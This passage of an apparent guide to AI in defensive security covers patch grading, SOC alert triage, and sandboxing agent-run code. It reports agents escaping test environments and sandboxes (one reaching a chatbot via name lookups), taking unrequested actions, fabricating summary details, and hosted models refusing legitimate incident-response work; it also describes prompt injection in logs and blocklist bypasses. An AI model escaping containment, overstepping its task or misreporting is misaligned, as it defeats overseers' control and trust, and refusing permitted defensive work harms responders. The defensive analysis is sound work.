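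Scores can also be too low. An agent correctly repaired a flaw in the web framework Fiber and added its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the harness recorded a failure. In other runs, a hidden safety check in Claude Code stalled for about two minutes before every command because the researchers' setup didn't recognise the model that the check called.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests asking sellers of patching tools which tests the patches had to pass, whether the agent had access to the internet or the code's change history, what build information it had, and how the seller counted timeouts. Buyers can learn more by trying the tool on flaws they have fixed in their own software but never disclosed, using a copy of the code from before each fix with all later history removed.

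### The cost of waiting

A known flaw stays open while people check the fix. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, and attackers can move much faster, as they did with Copy Fail. Anthropic therefore advises developers to release security fixes faster, and companies to spend less time testing them before installation.

In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

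The number shows that companies find the suggestions good enough to use, but not how many they rejected, how many they corrected first, or how many of the 2,100 flaws an attacker could still reach by another route. The same model, Opus 4.7, failed the maintainers' tests on about four in ten of Northwestern's bugs. The figure is also weak evidence for patching without people, since Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) says the similar tool the company previewed in February suggests patches "for human review". When 1Password asked for comment, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them and keeping experts in the software as the final reviewers.

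The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, but they still dispute whether a flawed patch is better than none while an attacker may be at work. Le and colleagues call a fix that silences the trigger but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That is a good argument against Fix A, which leaves the site open while the owner believes it is safe. It is too harsh on Fix B, which would stop the attack. Customers would lose some reports for an afternoon, and the company could install Fix C the next day.

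Releasing a patch like Fix B makes sense if everyone knows it is temporary and the flaw stays on the list of open problems. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a system that writes such temporary protections. Its developers examined 51 of its patches that stopped the original trigger and judged 34 acceptable as temporary protection. Half of those 34 were equivalent to the permanent repair made by the program's own developers. The other 17 of the 51 broke something the program was supposed to do, so even a temporary patch needs a quick check of normal use.

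Backporting, which means adapting an existing fix to an older version of the software, is easier to delegate than some other patching jobs because the maintainers have already found the cause of the flaw. The makers of Linux distributions do it constantly. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool could not build or test anything itself, but in 36 of 45 cases it produced a patch that stopped the trigger and passed the developers' test.

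A vice president at Veracode, which sells code-security tools, says in CyberScoop that it is too early to let agents merge their fixes freely. He also expects agents to produce more code than people can review, so much of the checking will have to be automatic, preferably done by a different tool from the one that wrote the patch. His caution about merging fits the evidence well. A model can write and test patches unsupervised on an isolated copy of the software, and perhaps install them in a minor internal tool that has thorough tests and can be restored quickly. A person should still approve releases of software that other people depend on.

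### A procedure for accepting a patch

Generating a patch is cheap. In 1Password's test, each attempt with automatic validation cost two to three dollars, not counting a person's time to confirm the result. The procedure below reserves that person's time for questions a machine can't settle.

1. Write down the root cause in a sentence or two before reading the patch. For the reports function, it might be: "The server opens whatever file the name leads to, without checking that the file is in the reports folder." Fix A clearly doesn't match, since it looks only at how the name begins. If a model wrote the explanation, a person should check it against the code before any agent works from it, given what wrong guidance did to the models in 1Password's study.

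2. Try variants of the trigger. Start by confirming that the proof of concept works on the old code, fails after the patch and works again when the patch is removed. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied this check to 23 patches and all of them passed, but its authors warn that it doesn't measure whether a patch is correct. For memory errors, a fuzzer can produce the variants. Shen and colleagues got a median of 33 new triggers per flaw in ten minutes from a fuzzer that started from the original one, against 4 from ordinary fuzzing. For a flaw in access rules, a second agent can try to defeat the patch, and someone should look for the same mistake in neighbouring functions.

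3. Run the maintainers' tests from a clean copy, because the agent may have changed the test files. The patched program shouldn't help to judge itself either, as happened in some early repair experiments on PHP that *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes. With a new flaw, nobody has yet written the test that would have caught the bad `range()` patch. Someone other than the patch's author should write one that covers legitimate use close to the flaw, such as opening `2026/march.txt`.

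4. Compare the program's behaviour before and after the patch on ordinary inputs, ideally a sample of what real users send. There is no reference fix to compare with, so some differences will be intentional. The author of the patch should have to explain each one.

5. Have a named owner review the patch, meaning someone who knows the software and will be responsible if it fails. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but slow, and reviewers have biases of their own. In an experiment by Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of patches, all of which models had written. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch in each pair, and some participants switched to that one.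 Participants also preferred patches that clearly explained how they fixed the flaw. A wrong patch can come with a clear explanation too, so the owner should compare the patch with the root cause from the first step and look at the test results before reading the model's account.

6. Release the patch in stages. Install it on a few machines, watch for errors and complaints, then extend it to the rest, and keep the previous version ready. Going back to that version reopens the flaw, which attackers may by then have found by studying the patch. The owner should therefore decide beforehand what will protect the system after a rollback, for example by taking the reports page offline until a better fix is ready.

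## Using a model on alerts and incidents

Until every machine has the fix, a company depends on noticing attacks. That is the job of a security operations centre, the team that watches the company's monitoring systems and responds to their alerts.

### One alert from arrival to closure

Suppose an alert reports that a computer on the network has contacted an address associated with password-stealing software. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university handle such a case. They check the outside address with reputation services, search the logs for the internal address that contacted it, find out which device was using that address at the time, and look up the device's owner. Two of the researchers worked shifts there as analysts. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between systems and only a little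 of it making judgments.

An agent can do all of these *searches* with read-only access and then *summarise* the results. A mistaken search wastes time but changes nothing.

If the summary points to an infection, the case becomes an incident, and the model can *build a timeline* of when the email arrived, when the employee opened the attachment and when an unknown program started. The model can rarely read all the logs. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), one small practice case based on 43 megabytes of recorded network traffic produced 47,991 log entries. Ordinary programs have to select and count entries first, and anything they leave out will be missing from the timeline.

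The model can then *recommend* closing the alert, isolating the computer or disabling the employee's account. If the harness has permission to carry out the recommendation, the model *acts*.

### Closing, isolating and disabling

| Decision | Cost of doing it wrongly | Cost of wrongly not doing it | Who notices a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | The attack continues | An analyst spends some minutes on a harmless alert | Probably nobody |
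| Isolate the computer | One person can't work, or many if it is a server | The intruder can use it to reach other machines | Its users, within minutes |
| Disable the account | The employee loses access to everything, and so does any program that uses the account | The intruder can log in from another machine | The employee, or whoever depends on the program |

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations. One analyst argued that locking an account by accident is no great problem, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager worried about a model isolating a critical server. Both views are reasonable because they concern different targets. An agent could have permission to disable ordinary staff accounts but not those that administrators or automatic jobs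 use.

Closing an alert requires the most certainty of the three decisions, although it looks the mildest. If checking an alert takes ten minutes and a missed attack would take a thousand hours of work to deal with, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 6,000. Being 99% sure that an alert is harmless is therefore far from enough to justify closing it. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms for this reason, although too many false alarms also wear analysts down.

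### Why models dismiss real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often agents dismiss real attacks when no analyst is involved. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack, and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents all used GPT-4.1 and followed five common designs. The simplest made a few searches and answered. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations or reviewed their own answers. The simplest design did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

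The agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. Self-review made the decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

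The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second argues against it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs.

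It may not do as well elsewhere. The researchers designed it after studying failures on these same alerts, and the attack alerts were very similar. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A simple filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well any of these agents would spot an intruder already inside the network.

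GPT-4.1 is also an old model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two small sets totalling 135 alerts, and did well on the real attacks. But in that test the model received the relevant network recording with each alert, whereas Tsegai and colleagues' agents had to find the evidence themselves, which is probably the harder part, as it is with vulnerabilities.

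### Analysts working with a model

The most detailed independent study is the university's, although the researchers were evaluating a tool they had built. Their agent ran on a local model, usually GLM-4.7-Flash, and drafted a report for each alert. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

With the agent, the three analysts took a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes per alert. The first had estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand and the second about 15. The third had estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so 20.6 minutes could be faster or slower than working by hand. Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30 to 50%. This is rough, because it compares recorded times with the analysts' own guesses, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent. The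 recorded times also include interruptions, so the work itself may have taken less time.

The analysts used the agent's text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were about a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often do this, but the agent had no way to look that up. Nobody reinvestigated the alerts independently, so the study can't measure how often the agent and the analyst were both wrong.

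Analysts elsewhere also seem to use models more for understanding than for deciding. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a model over ten months, and found that the analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at.

Vendors report the largest gains. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial of the company's own agent, in which 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it judges harmless. With a less accurate agent and more malicious email, the figure fell to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of the gain came from having fewer emails to sort.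 Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts but still went through all 25 emails were not reliably faster than those without it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without a Dropzone AI product in simulated investigations. Analysts with the product were 45% faster in the first scenario and 61% faster in the second. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, they reached the right conclusion 97% of the time in the first scenario, compared with 68% for analysts without it, and 85% compared with 63% in the second. The only figures on analysts' accuracy under controlled conditions appear to come from vendors and their partners.

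Averages can also hide the fact that a model slows some people down. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22 to 26% faster, but experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also cites records from live operations, where the time to resolve an incident fell by about 30%. It adds that most such figures measure elapsed time rather than effort, and don't separately measure the work of correcting a model's mistakes.

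### How analysts come to accept wrong answers

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine failed to flag.

Microsoft's trial measured this bias in security analysts. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent labelled harmless, with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. The instructions had warned them that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Each queue also contained a harmless email labelled malicious, and that label made no clear difference. Analysts checked the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious but trusted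 it when it labelled one harmless. The opposite would be safer if missed attacks do more harm than false alarms.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from seeing the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. Hiding those emails saves a lot of time, but 54% of the analysts caught the mislabelled email, and none would have caught it if the agent had already closed it. Hiding cleared emails makes most sense for a company that would otherwise leave many reports unread.

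A model can include made-up details in a well-written incident summary. In one university case, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked just like the genuine findings, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where it had come from. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary can read well even if it leaves out, for example, a second infected laptop.

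Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance the most serious of the five risks they assessed. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience and feeling less personally responsible when a machine contributes to the decision. One manager said that because the model works well, people skip a review when that is easier, and then keep skipping it. Some interviewees thought only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although models are supposed to help juniors most. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent only to experienced analysts, but one analyst still said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

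Analysts who rely on a model may also lose skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent help felt they understood the most but learned the least. It is still a guess that the same happens to security analysts over several years, but a team that waits for proof may have no one left who can check the model.

### Making errors easier to catch

Each claim in a model's report should link to the log line behind it, and the harness should fetch that line and show it beside the claim. An analyst told Thurner and colleagues that models' citations are not always reliable. At the university, analysts hardly used the agent while it presented its search results as text, even when the text was correct. Then an ordinary program began attaching a screenshot of each lookup, which the model could not invent. By the last four weeks of the recorded period, analysts were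 using the agent on 47.9% of alerts. Other changes and shift patterns may have contributed to the increase, but the analysts had asked for this kind of evidence.

Ease of checking also matters outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Explanations alone may not help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a tool that explained its output to analysts but did not make them more accurate in live use.

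The harness should list every search, including those that found nothing, with the machines and hours each covered, because links don't show what a report leaves out. The team can also require a positive reason for closing an alert. One manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft. "The transfer matches the scheduled backup job" would be a good reason to close such an alert, but "no suspicious activity found" would not.

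On some alerts, analysts should write down their own verdict before seeing the model's. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, and it gives them practice. It takes longer, so few teams could do it for every alert.

A colleague should also recheck some closed alerts without seeing the earlier verdict, because a wrong "harmless" label strongly influenced analysts in Microsoft's trial. A random sample will find few missed attacks. Suppose a team gets 10,000 alerts a month, ten of them from real attacks, and the model closes four of those ten. The model is right in 99.96% of the cases it closes, yet it misses 40% of the attacks. A random sample of 200 closed alerts has only about an 8% chance of including any of the four. The team will learn more by choosing many of the 200 from alerts closed after searches that returned nothing, and by having testers stage harmless attacks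 to see whether the model escalates them.

### Evidence written by the attacker

An attacker can hide a prompt injection in parts of the evidence that an analyst may never look at, such as the browser name recorded in a web server's log, email text that the mail program doesn't display, or the messages and file names inside a malicious program. The attacker may want the model to call the activity harmless. If the model has tools, the attacker may also try to make it isolate an important server or send evidence outside the company.

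A model can confuse the parts of its input even without an attacker. One alert at the university included a link to known malware as background, and the agent wrongly reported that the malware was on the computer. Several of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees brought up prompt injection unasked, and one said that no reliable defence exists yet.

Keeping the model that reads logs separate from the part that acts limits the damage an attacker can do by planting instructions in the logs. The reading model gets no tools or passwords. It fills in a short form with a verdict from a fixed list, the numbers of the relevant log lines and the identifier of one computer. An ordinary program checks that the computer exists and that the log lines mention it. A second model or a fixed rule then selects from a few permitted actions, using only the form. The attacker's text never reaches the part that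 can act, so it can't give that part instructions. A free-text summary could carry those instructions, so it should go only to the analyst.

The attacker can still trick the reading model into choosing the wrong verdict or the wrong computer, so a cap on isolations and a rule against closing alerts based only on that model's verdict still matter. Read-only tools also carry some risk. An agent's query to an outside lookup service could expose a password from the logs.

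### Refusals, confidentiality and outages

A hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines, can fail responders during an incident, as commercial models failed Hugging Face in July. The intruder was an autonomous agent, which OpenAI (2026) identified on 21 July as its own models under test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that analysing the agent's actions meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

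The disclosure did not name the commercial models. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company's later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused much, but not all, of the work.

Agents using GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

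Hugging Face also credits a model that sorts its alerts with detecting the attack. However, the attack began on 9 July, and the company detected it only the following week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the alerts were not given high enough priority, so the signals were not connected during the attack. The company has since changed its system to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

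Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Logs can contain patient records, payments and customers' names, and sending them to a hosted model gives another company a copy. All but one of Thurner and colleagues' 25 interviewees distrusted model providers, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their security work. Even in-house, an assistant with the wrong permissions can show one employee's data to another, and a company that monitors several customers has to keep each customer's evidence separate.

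A hosted model can also become unavailable because the provider has an outage or the responders have disconnected their own network from the internet. Governments can withdraw access too, and Willison mentions that the US government banned Fable in June 2026. But a local model can also fail, especially if it runs on servers the intruder controls. When the university's agent was down for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back.

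Hugging Face advises teams to test a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an incident. The model should sit on a separate network with its own accounts, so that an intruder in the main network can't easily reach it. The university's model ran on a single machine, which was enough for looking things up and drafting reports. Before relying on its own model in a large investigation, though, a team should try it on the records of a past incident. The team should also rehearse an incident with every model switched off, to find out who can still search the logs by hand.

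## Running model-written code in isolation

Responders who find an unknown program on a laptop often have to run it to learn what it does. If an agent is helping them, the agent has to run it too, and the team needs somewhere to run it without infecting a second machine.

### Why security work requires running code

To check a vulnerability, an agent also has to run code. It builds the vulnerable version of the software, which may be ten years old and need an equally old compiler, then runs the proof of concept and examines the crash. For fuzzing, the model may write the small program that passes each malformed input to the code under test. Malware authors often scramble their code to make it hard to read, so an analyst runs it and records which files it changes and which addresses it contacts.

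*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security firm Mandiant, recommends that agents supply a test with every finding. The test runs automatically in a monitored sandbox, and the team discards the finding if the test fails. A badly made test can crash an unrelated background process, which the model may then report as a success. This mistake is less likely in a sandbox that contains little besides the program under test.

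### Mistakes, hostile code and agents that go too far

The most ordinary danger is a mistaken command. An agent that needs disk space for a build might delete the folder with the only copy of the evidence. Fairly light isolation is enough to stop a mistake like this, because the command isn't designed to get around a barrier.

Hostile code is different because its author may have planned for a sandbox. Besides malware, a stranger's proof of concept, an unfamiliar package's installation script or a source code comment containing a prompt injection can be hostile.

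An agent can also go beyond its task without any attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested agents on 500 harmless tasks. In that test, removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Capable agents have also got around their containment. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September report from OpenAI about an agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot through internet name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped their test environment. A team should plan for such an agent as it would for a skilled intruder.

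Written instructions are a poor defence against any of this. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, found that the description of OpenCode's editing tool includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the code doesn't check this. Lists of forbidden commands are also weak, because several commands can usually do the same thing. A paper in Rashidi's review tested 1,709 such lists from public projects and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. A sandbox limits the damage regardless of which command ran or why.

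### Kinds of isolation

Every program relies on the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the code inside uses the same kernel as the *host*, the machine that runs the sandbox. If it does, a kernel flaw like Copy Fail may give that code control of the host.

| Kind | Where the boundary lies | What the code shares with the host | Main cost | Suits |
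|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | In the kernel, which refuses certain files, connections and operations | The kernel and installed software | Working out which files each tool needs | Mistaken commands |
| Container | In the kernel, which shows the program its own set of files and processes | The kernel | A short delay for each start, and images to maintain | Mistakes while building known software |
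| Container with a substitute kernel | In a program that answers most requests in the kernel's place | A small part of the kernel | Slower file access, and some tools fail | Unfamiliar code |
| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | In the program that executes the code | That program and the kernel beneath it | Code must be compiled for the runtime | Small add-ons from strangers |
| Small virtual machine | In simulated hardware | The processor and the software that runs the virtual machine | More memory, and awkward file sharing | Hostile code and agents that go too far |
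| Separate hardware | Between two physical machines | Only what someone connects | Buying, resetting and reinstalling machines | Malware that avoids virtual machines, and flaws in hardware |

*Operating-system rules* are the fastest form of isolation. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a Linux sandbox of this kind that adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. On the same computer, Docker, the best-known container software, took 44 times as long as Sandlock to start and finish a trivial command. That difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. The database Redis ran at full speed in Sandlock but at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Wang and Zheng, one of whom works for the company behind Sandlock, acknowledge that it doesn't protect against kernel flaws. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on servers that several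 customers share.

*Containers* are convenient because an old compiler and all the files it needs can go into one image, which any machine with Docker can run. Their weakness is that they share the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products in May, using their default settings. During the study period, the container engine in one of them, Daytona, had four published flaws that could let code escape. Daytona's default settings also switched off several protections that containers normally have, so the use of containers only partly explains its poor result.

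gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, and it had no published flaws of that type in the same period. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The model took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. Fuzzing is another matter, because the program under test runs over and over with no model call in between.

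*WebAssembly* is a compact program format whose runtime gives each program only the functions the operator chooses. In *Kirin* (2026), about 720 WebAssembly services started in a minute, compared with 180 in Docker. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) tested a small program for mobile networks and found that WebAssembly added 29% to its processing load and a container added 65%, though WebAssembly used slightly more memory. Neither test involved security tools. An old program generally can't run in WebAssembly with its original compiler and debugger. Recompiling it for WebAssembly changes its memory layout, so a memory error may behave differently or disappear.

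*Small virtual machines*, or microVMs, run their own stripped-down Linux kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to get through the software that simulates the hardware. Wang and Zheng estimate that Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, starts a microVM in about a tenth of a second. MicroVMs are the best general choice for hostile code, but a buyer should also check whether a product's engine is up to date and has been independently tested. Two of the three microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested came with engines that had known flaws and hadn't been updated for over a year (399 and 471 days). The container product was up to date. Firecracker had two flaws in 2026 that could let code escape. The engine in the third product, microsandbox, had no published flaws, but nobody had published any fuzzing or academic study of it either, so the absence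 of known flaws is weak evidence that it is secure.

*Separate hardware* is a computer that the team can do without. It is useful because some malware does nothing when it detects a virtual machine, and a flaw in a device's own firmware may not appear in a simulation. Resetting a physical machine takes much longer than deleting a virtual one, and an infection in its firmware can survive reinstallation. For the most capable agents, it makes sense to run the microVM on a dedicated server.

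Strong isolation usually adds relatively little time. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent and its supervising software in separate virtual machines, so that an agent that takes over its own machine can't switch off its supervisor. On 12 tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol, model calls took more than 70% of the total time, with or without the separation. The security benefit is harder to measure. According to Rashidi, none of the papers on isolation or permissions compared the two approaches on the same attacks.

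### How many agents run in a sandbox

Many coding agents still run without isolation. Of the 13 open-source agents that Rombaut examined, five ran commands in Docker containers and OpenAI's Codex CLI used operating-system rules. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode ran commands directly on the user's computer. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 40 coding harnesses for ten kinds of protection, including network isolation and limits on file access. About half of the protections they confirmed were off by default.

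Most users don't seem to make up for this themselves. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) ran the agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 (51.5%) never had. Most of those who didn't use a sandbox had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey was small and informal, and Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts and a university course. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among ordinary programmers.

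People who had tried a sandbox complained most often about networking, setting up their tools again and sharing files. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, to address these problems. One command starts a virtual machine that already contains Claude Code and has access to the user's working folder. The user can also block all internet destinations except Anthropic's model service.

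SideKernel had 19 of the 23 convenience features Prasakis tested for, the same number as Docker's own microVM product and seven more than the other three. Prasakis chose the tests, which did not measure resistance to attack. Some of these features also weaken the isolation. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder, and any network service it starts becomes reachable from the user's computer. Prasakis openly accepts these risks, and they are reasonable for everyday programming. Before examining malware, though, the user would have to start from an empty folder and cut off the network.

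### What a strong boundary leaves open

A sandbox that code cannot break out of can still leak through connections its owner deliberately provided. Ghosh points out that an agent normally needs network access, credentials and a way to return its work, and it can do harm through each of these.

The safest way to set up network access is to block everything, then allow what the job needs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces this principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted systems in which "the default situation is lack of access". Coding agents usually inherit the user's files, passwords and connections instead. Zhu and colleagues planted malicious material in coding tasks and measured the effect of cutting off the network. Attacks succeeded in 57.1% of runs with the network on and 0.8% with it off. Success on the legitimate tasks also fell by 24.5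 percentage points, because some of them needed the network.

A monitored proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of another, can recover part of that loss. Ghosh's Tracekit Box runs each job in a microVM with no network card, so every request has to go to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up internet names itself and refuses addresses inside the company. It connects to hosts on the allowlist and holds any other request for up to two minutes while a person decides. It also keeps a signed record of its decisions. The proxy controls which hosts the agent contacts, but it usually can't inspect what the agent sends them. An allowed service that fetches content for its users can pass data to a host the proxy would have refused.

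*Credentials* are safest outside the sandbox, since an agent can leak any password it can read. In Tracekit Box, the agent sees only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key on requests to the right host. SideKernel keeps the user's Claude login outside the sandbox in a similar way. The agent can't steal the key, but it can still do anything the key allows while the proxy is adding it. The key therefore needs limited permissions and an early expiry. Czarniak recommends tokens that work for only one code repository and one branch and expire soon after the job.

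Shared services can connect sandboxes that look separate. Suppose every job saves downloaded packages in one common store. Hostile code in one sandbox could replace a package there, and the next job or a developer would install it. Sandboxes should therefore be able to read from the store but not write to it. Czarniak suggests a central store that checks packages before anyone can use them.

The agent's results are meant to leave the sandbox. A patch may contain a changed build script, which another machine will later run automatically with far more access than the agent had. Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a list of changes, accepts or rejects each file separately, and requires explicit consent for sensitive ones. A file that triggers a crash is still dangerous outside the sandbox, so nobody should open it on an ordinary computer.

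Using a new machine for every job removes whatever the previous job left behind. Snapshots, saved copies of a machine's state, make this practical. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing a sandbox with three large packages took 17.4 seconds when the host had to download everything, with 15 of those seconds spent on one layer of the image. Restoring a snapshot with one of the packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Teams have to take the snapshot before any hostile material enters the machine, or restoring it will bring that material back. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall anything the agent has already sent over the network.

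### A sandbox for reproducing a memory error

Suppose a stranger reports that an old version of an image library writes past the end of a block of memory when it opens a certain photo. The agent has to build that version, confirm the crash and produce the smallest photo that causes it. The team could use this specification:

| Specification | Reason |
|---|---|
| One new microVM for this report | The photo may use the flaw to run code, so the sandbox shouldn't share a kernel with anything else. |
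| A host server that does only such jobs, with a named person who installs its updates | If code does get out, it finds little of value, and known flaws don't stay open for a year. |
| A snapshot with the compiler, debugger, AddressSanitizer and the packages the library needs | The job needs no downloads, and every attempt starts from the same state. |
| Read-only copies of the source code and the photo, and no other company files | The agent can't damage the originals, and hostile code has little to steal. |
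| The harness outside the machine, with one channel for sending commands in and getting text back | The sandbox needs no connection to the model and no key for using it. |
| No network, including name lookups | An image library can crash without one. |
| No passwords, keys or tokens | Nothing in the job requires a login. |
| An ordinary user account | A mistaken command can't delete the tools, and hostile code has one more obstacle. |
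| Four processors, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk | A damaged photo can make a program request enormous amounts of memory. |
| Two minutes per run, 50 runs and three hours in total | The program may loop forever, or the agent may keep retrying an idea that doesn't work. |
| A log of every command and its output, which the harness keeps | Code inside the machine can't alter it. |
| Only three results: the smaller photo, the crash report as plain text and the list of build commands | Everything else disappears, including compiled programs. |
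| Deletion of the machine at the end | The next job starts clean. |

The memory limit has to count only the memory in use. AddressSanitizer reserves a vast range of addresses and leaves most of it empty, so a limit on reserved addresses would stop the program before it opened the photo. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock's memory limit counts reserved addresses, which would make it awkward for this job. The other numbers are starting points, and a browser would need far more memory and perhaps hours to build.

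When the agent finishes, the harness starts a second new machine, runs the build commands and opens the smaller photo there. If the library crashes in the same place, the harness has confirmed the result without relying on the agent's account. A person can then read the crash report, keeping in mind that the attacker may have written any text in it.

Suppose the build fails because the library needs an old compression package that isn't in the snapshot. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 agent sessions, mostly data analysis and programming, and in 30.8% of them the agent needed new packages after its first step. Letting the sandbox connect to a public package site would be a quick fix, but it would also give a machine containing a hostile photo a way to reach the internet.

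A slower method keeps the network off. The agent reports the name and version of the package it needs, and the harness looks for it in the company's own store. If the package isn't there, a separate machine without the photo or the source code downloads it and checks that its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, matches the one its developers published. A person approves any package the company has never used, because models sometimes invent package names and attackers can publish malware under those names. The harness then adds the package to a new snapshot and restarts the job.

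This would be tedious for a program that needs fifty packages, so the team could split the job in two. First, a machine without the photo builds the library and may read from the company's store through a proxy. The harness then takes a snapshot of the finished build, starts a new machine from it with no network, and only then adds the photo. Wang and Zheng recommend a similar separation because installing software needs a network and testing it often doesn't. A malicious package could still tamper with the build and produce a false crash, so the report should list every package and its source.

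### When an agent can run unsupervised

An agent can reasonably run code in a sandbox without anyone watching if all of these conditions hold:

- The owner could accept the loss or publication of everything inside, including the source code. For a company's secret code, this makes the absence of a network much more important.
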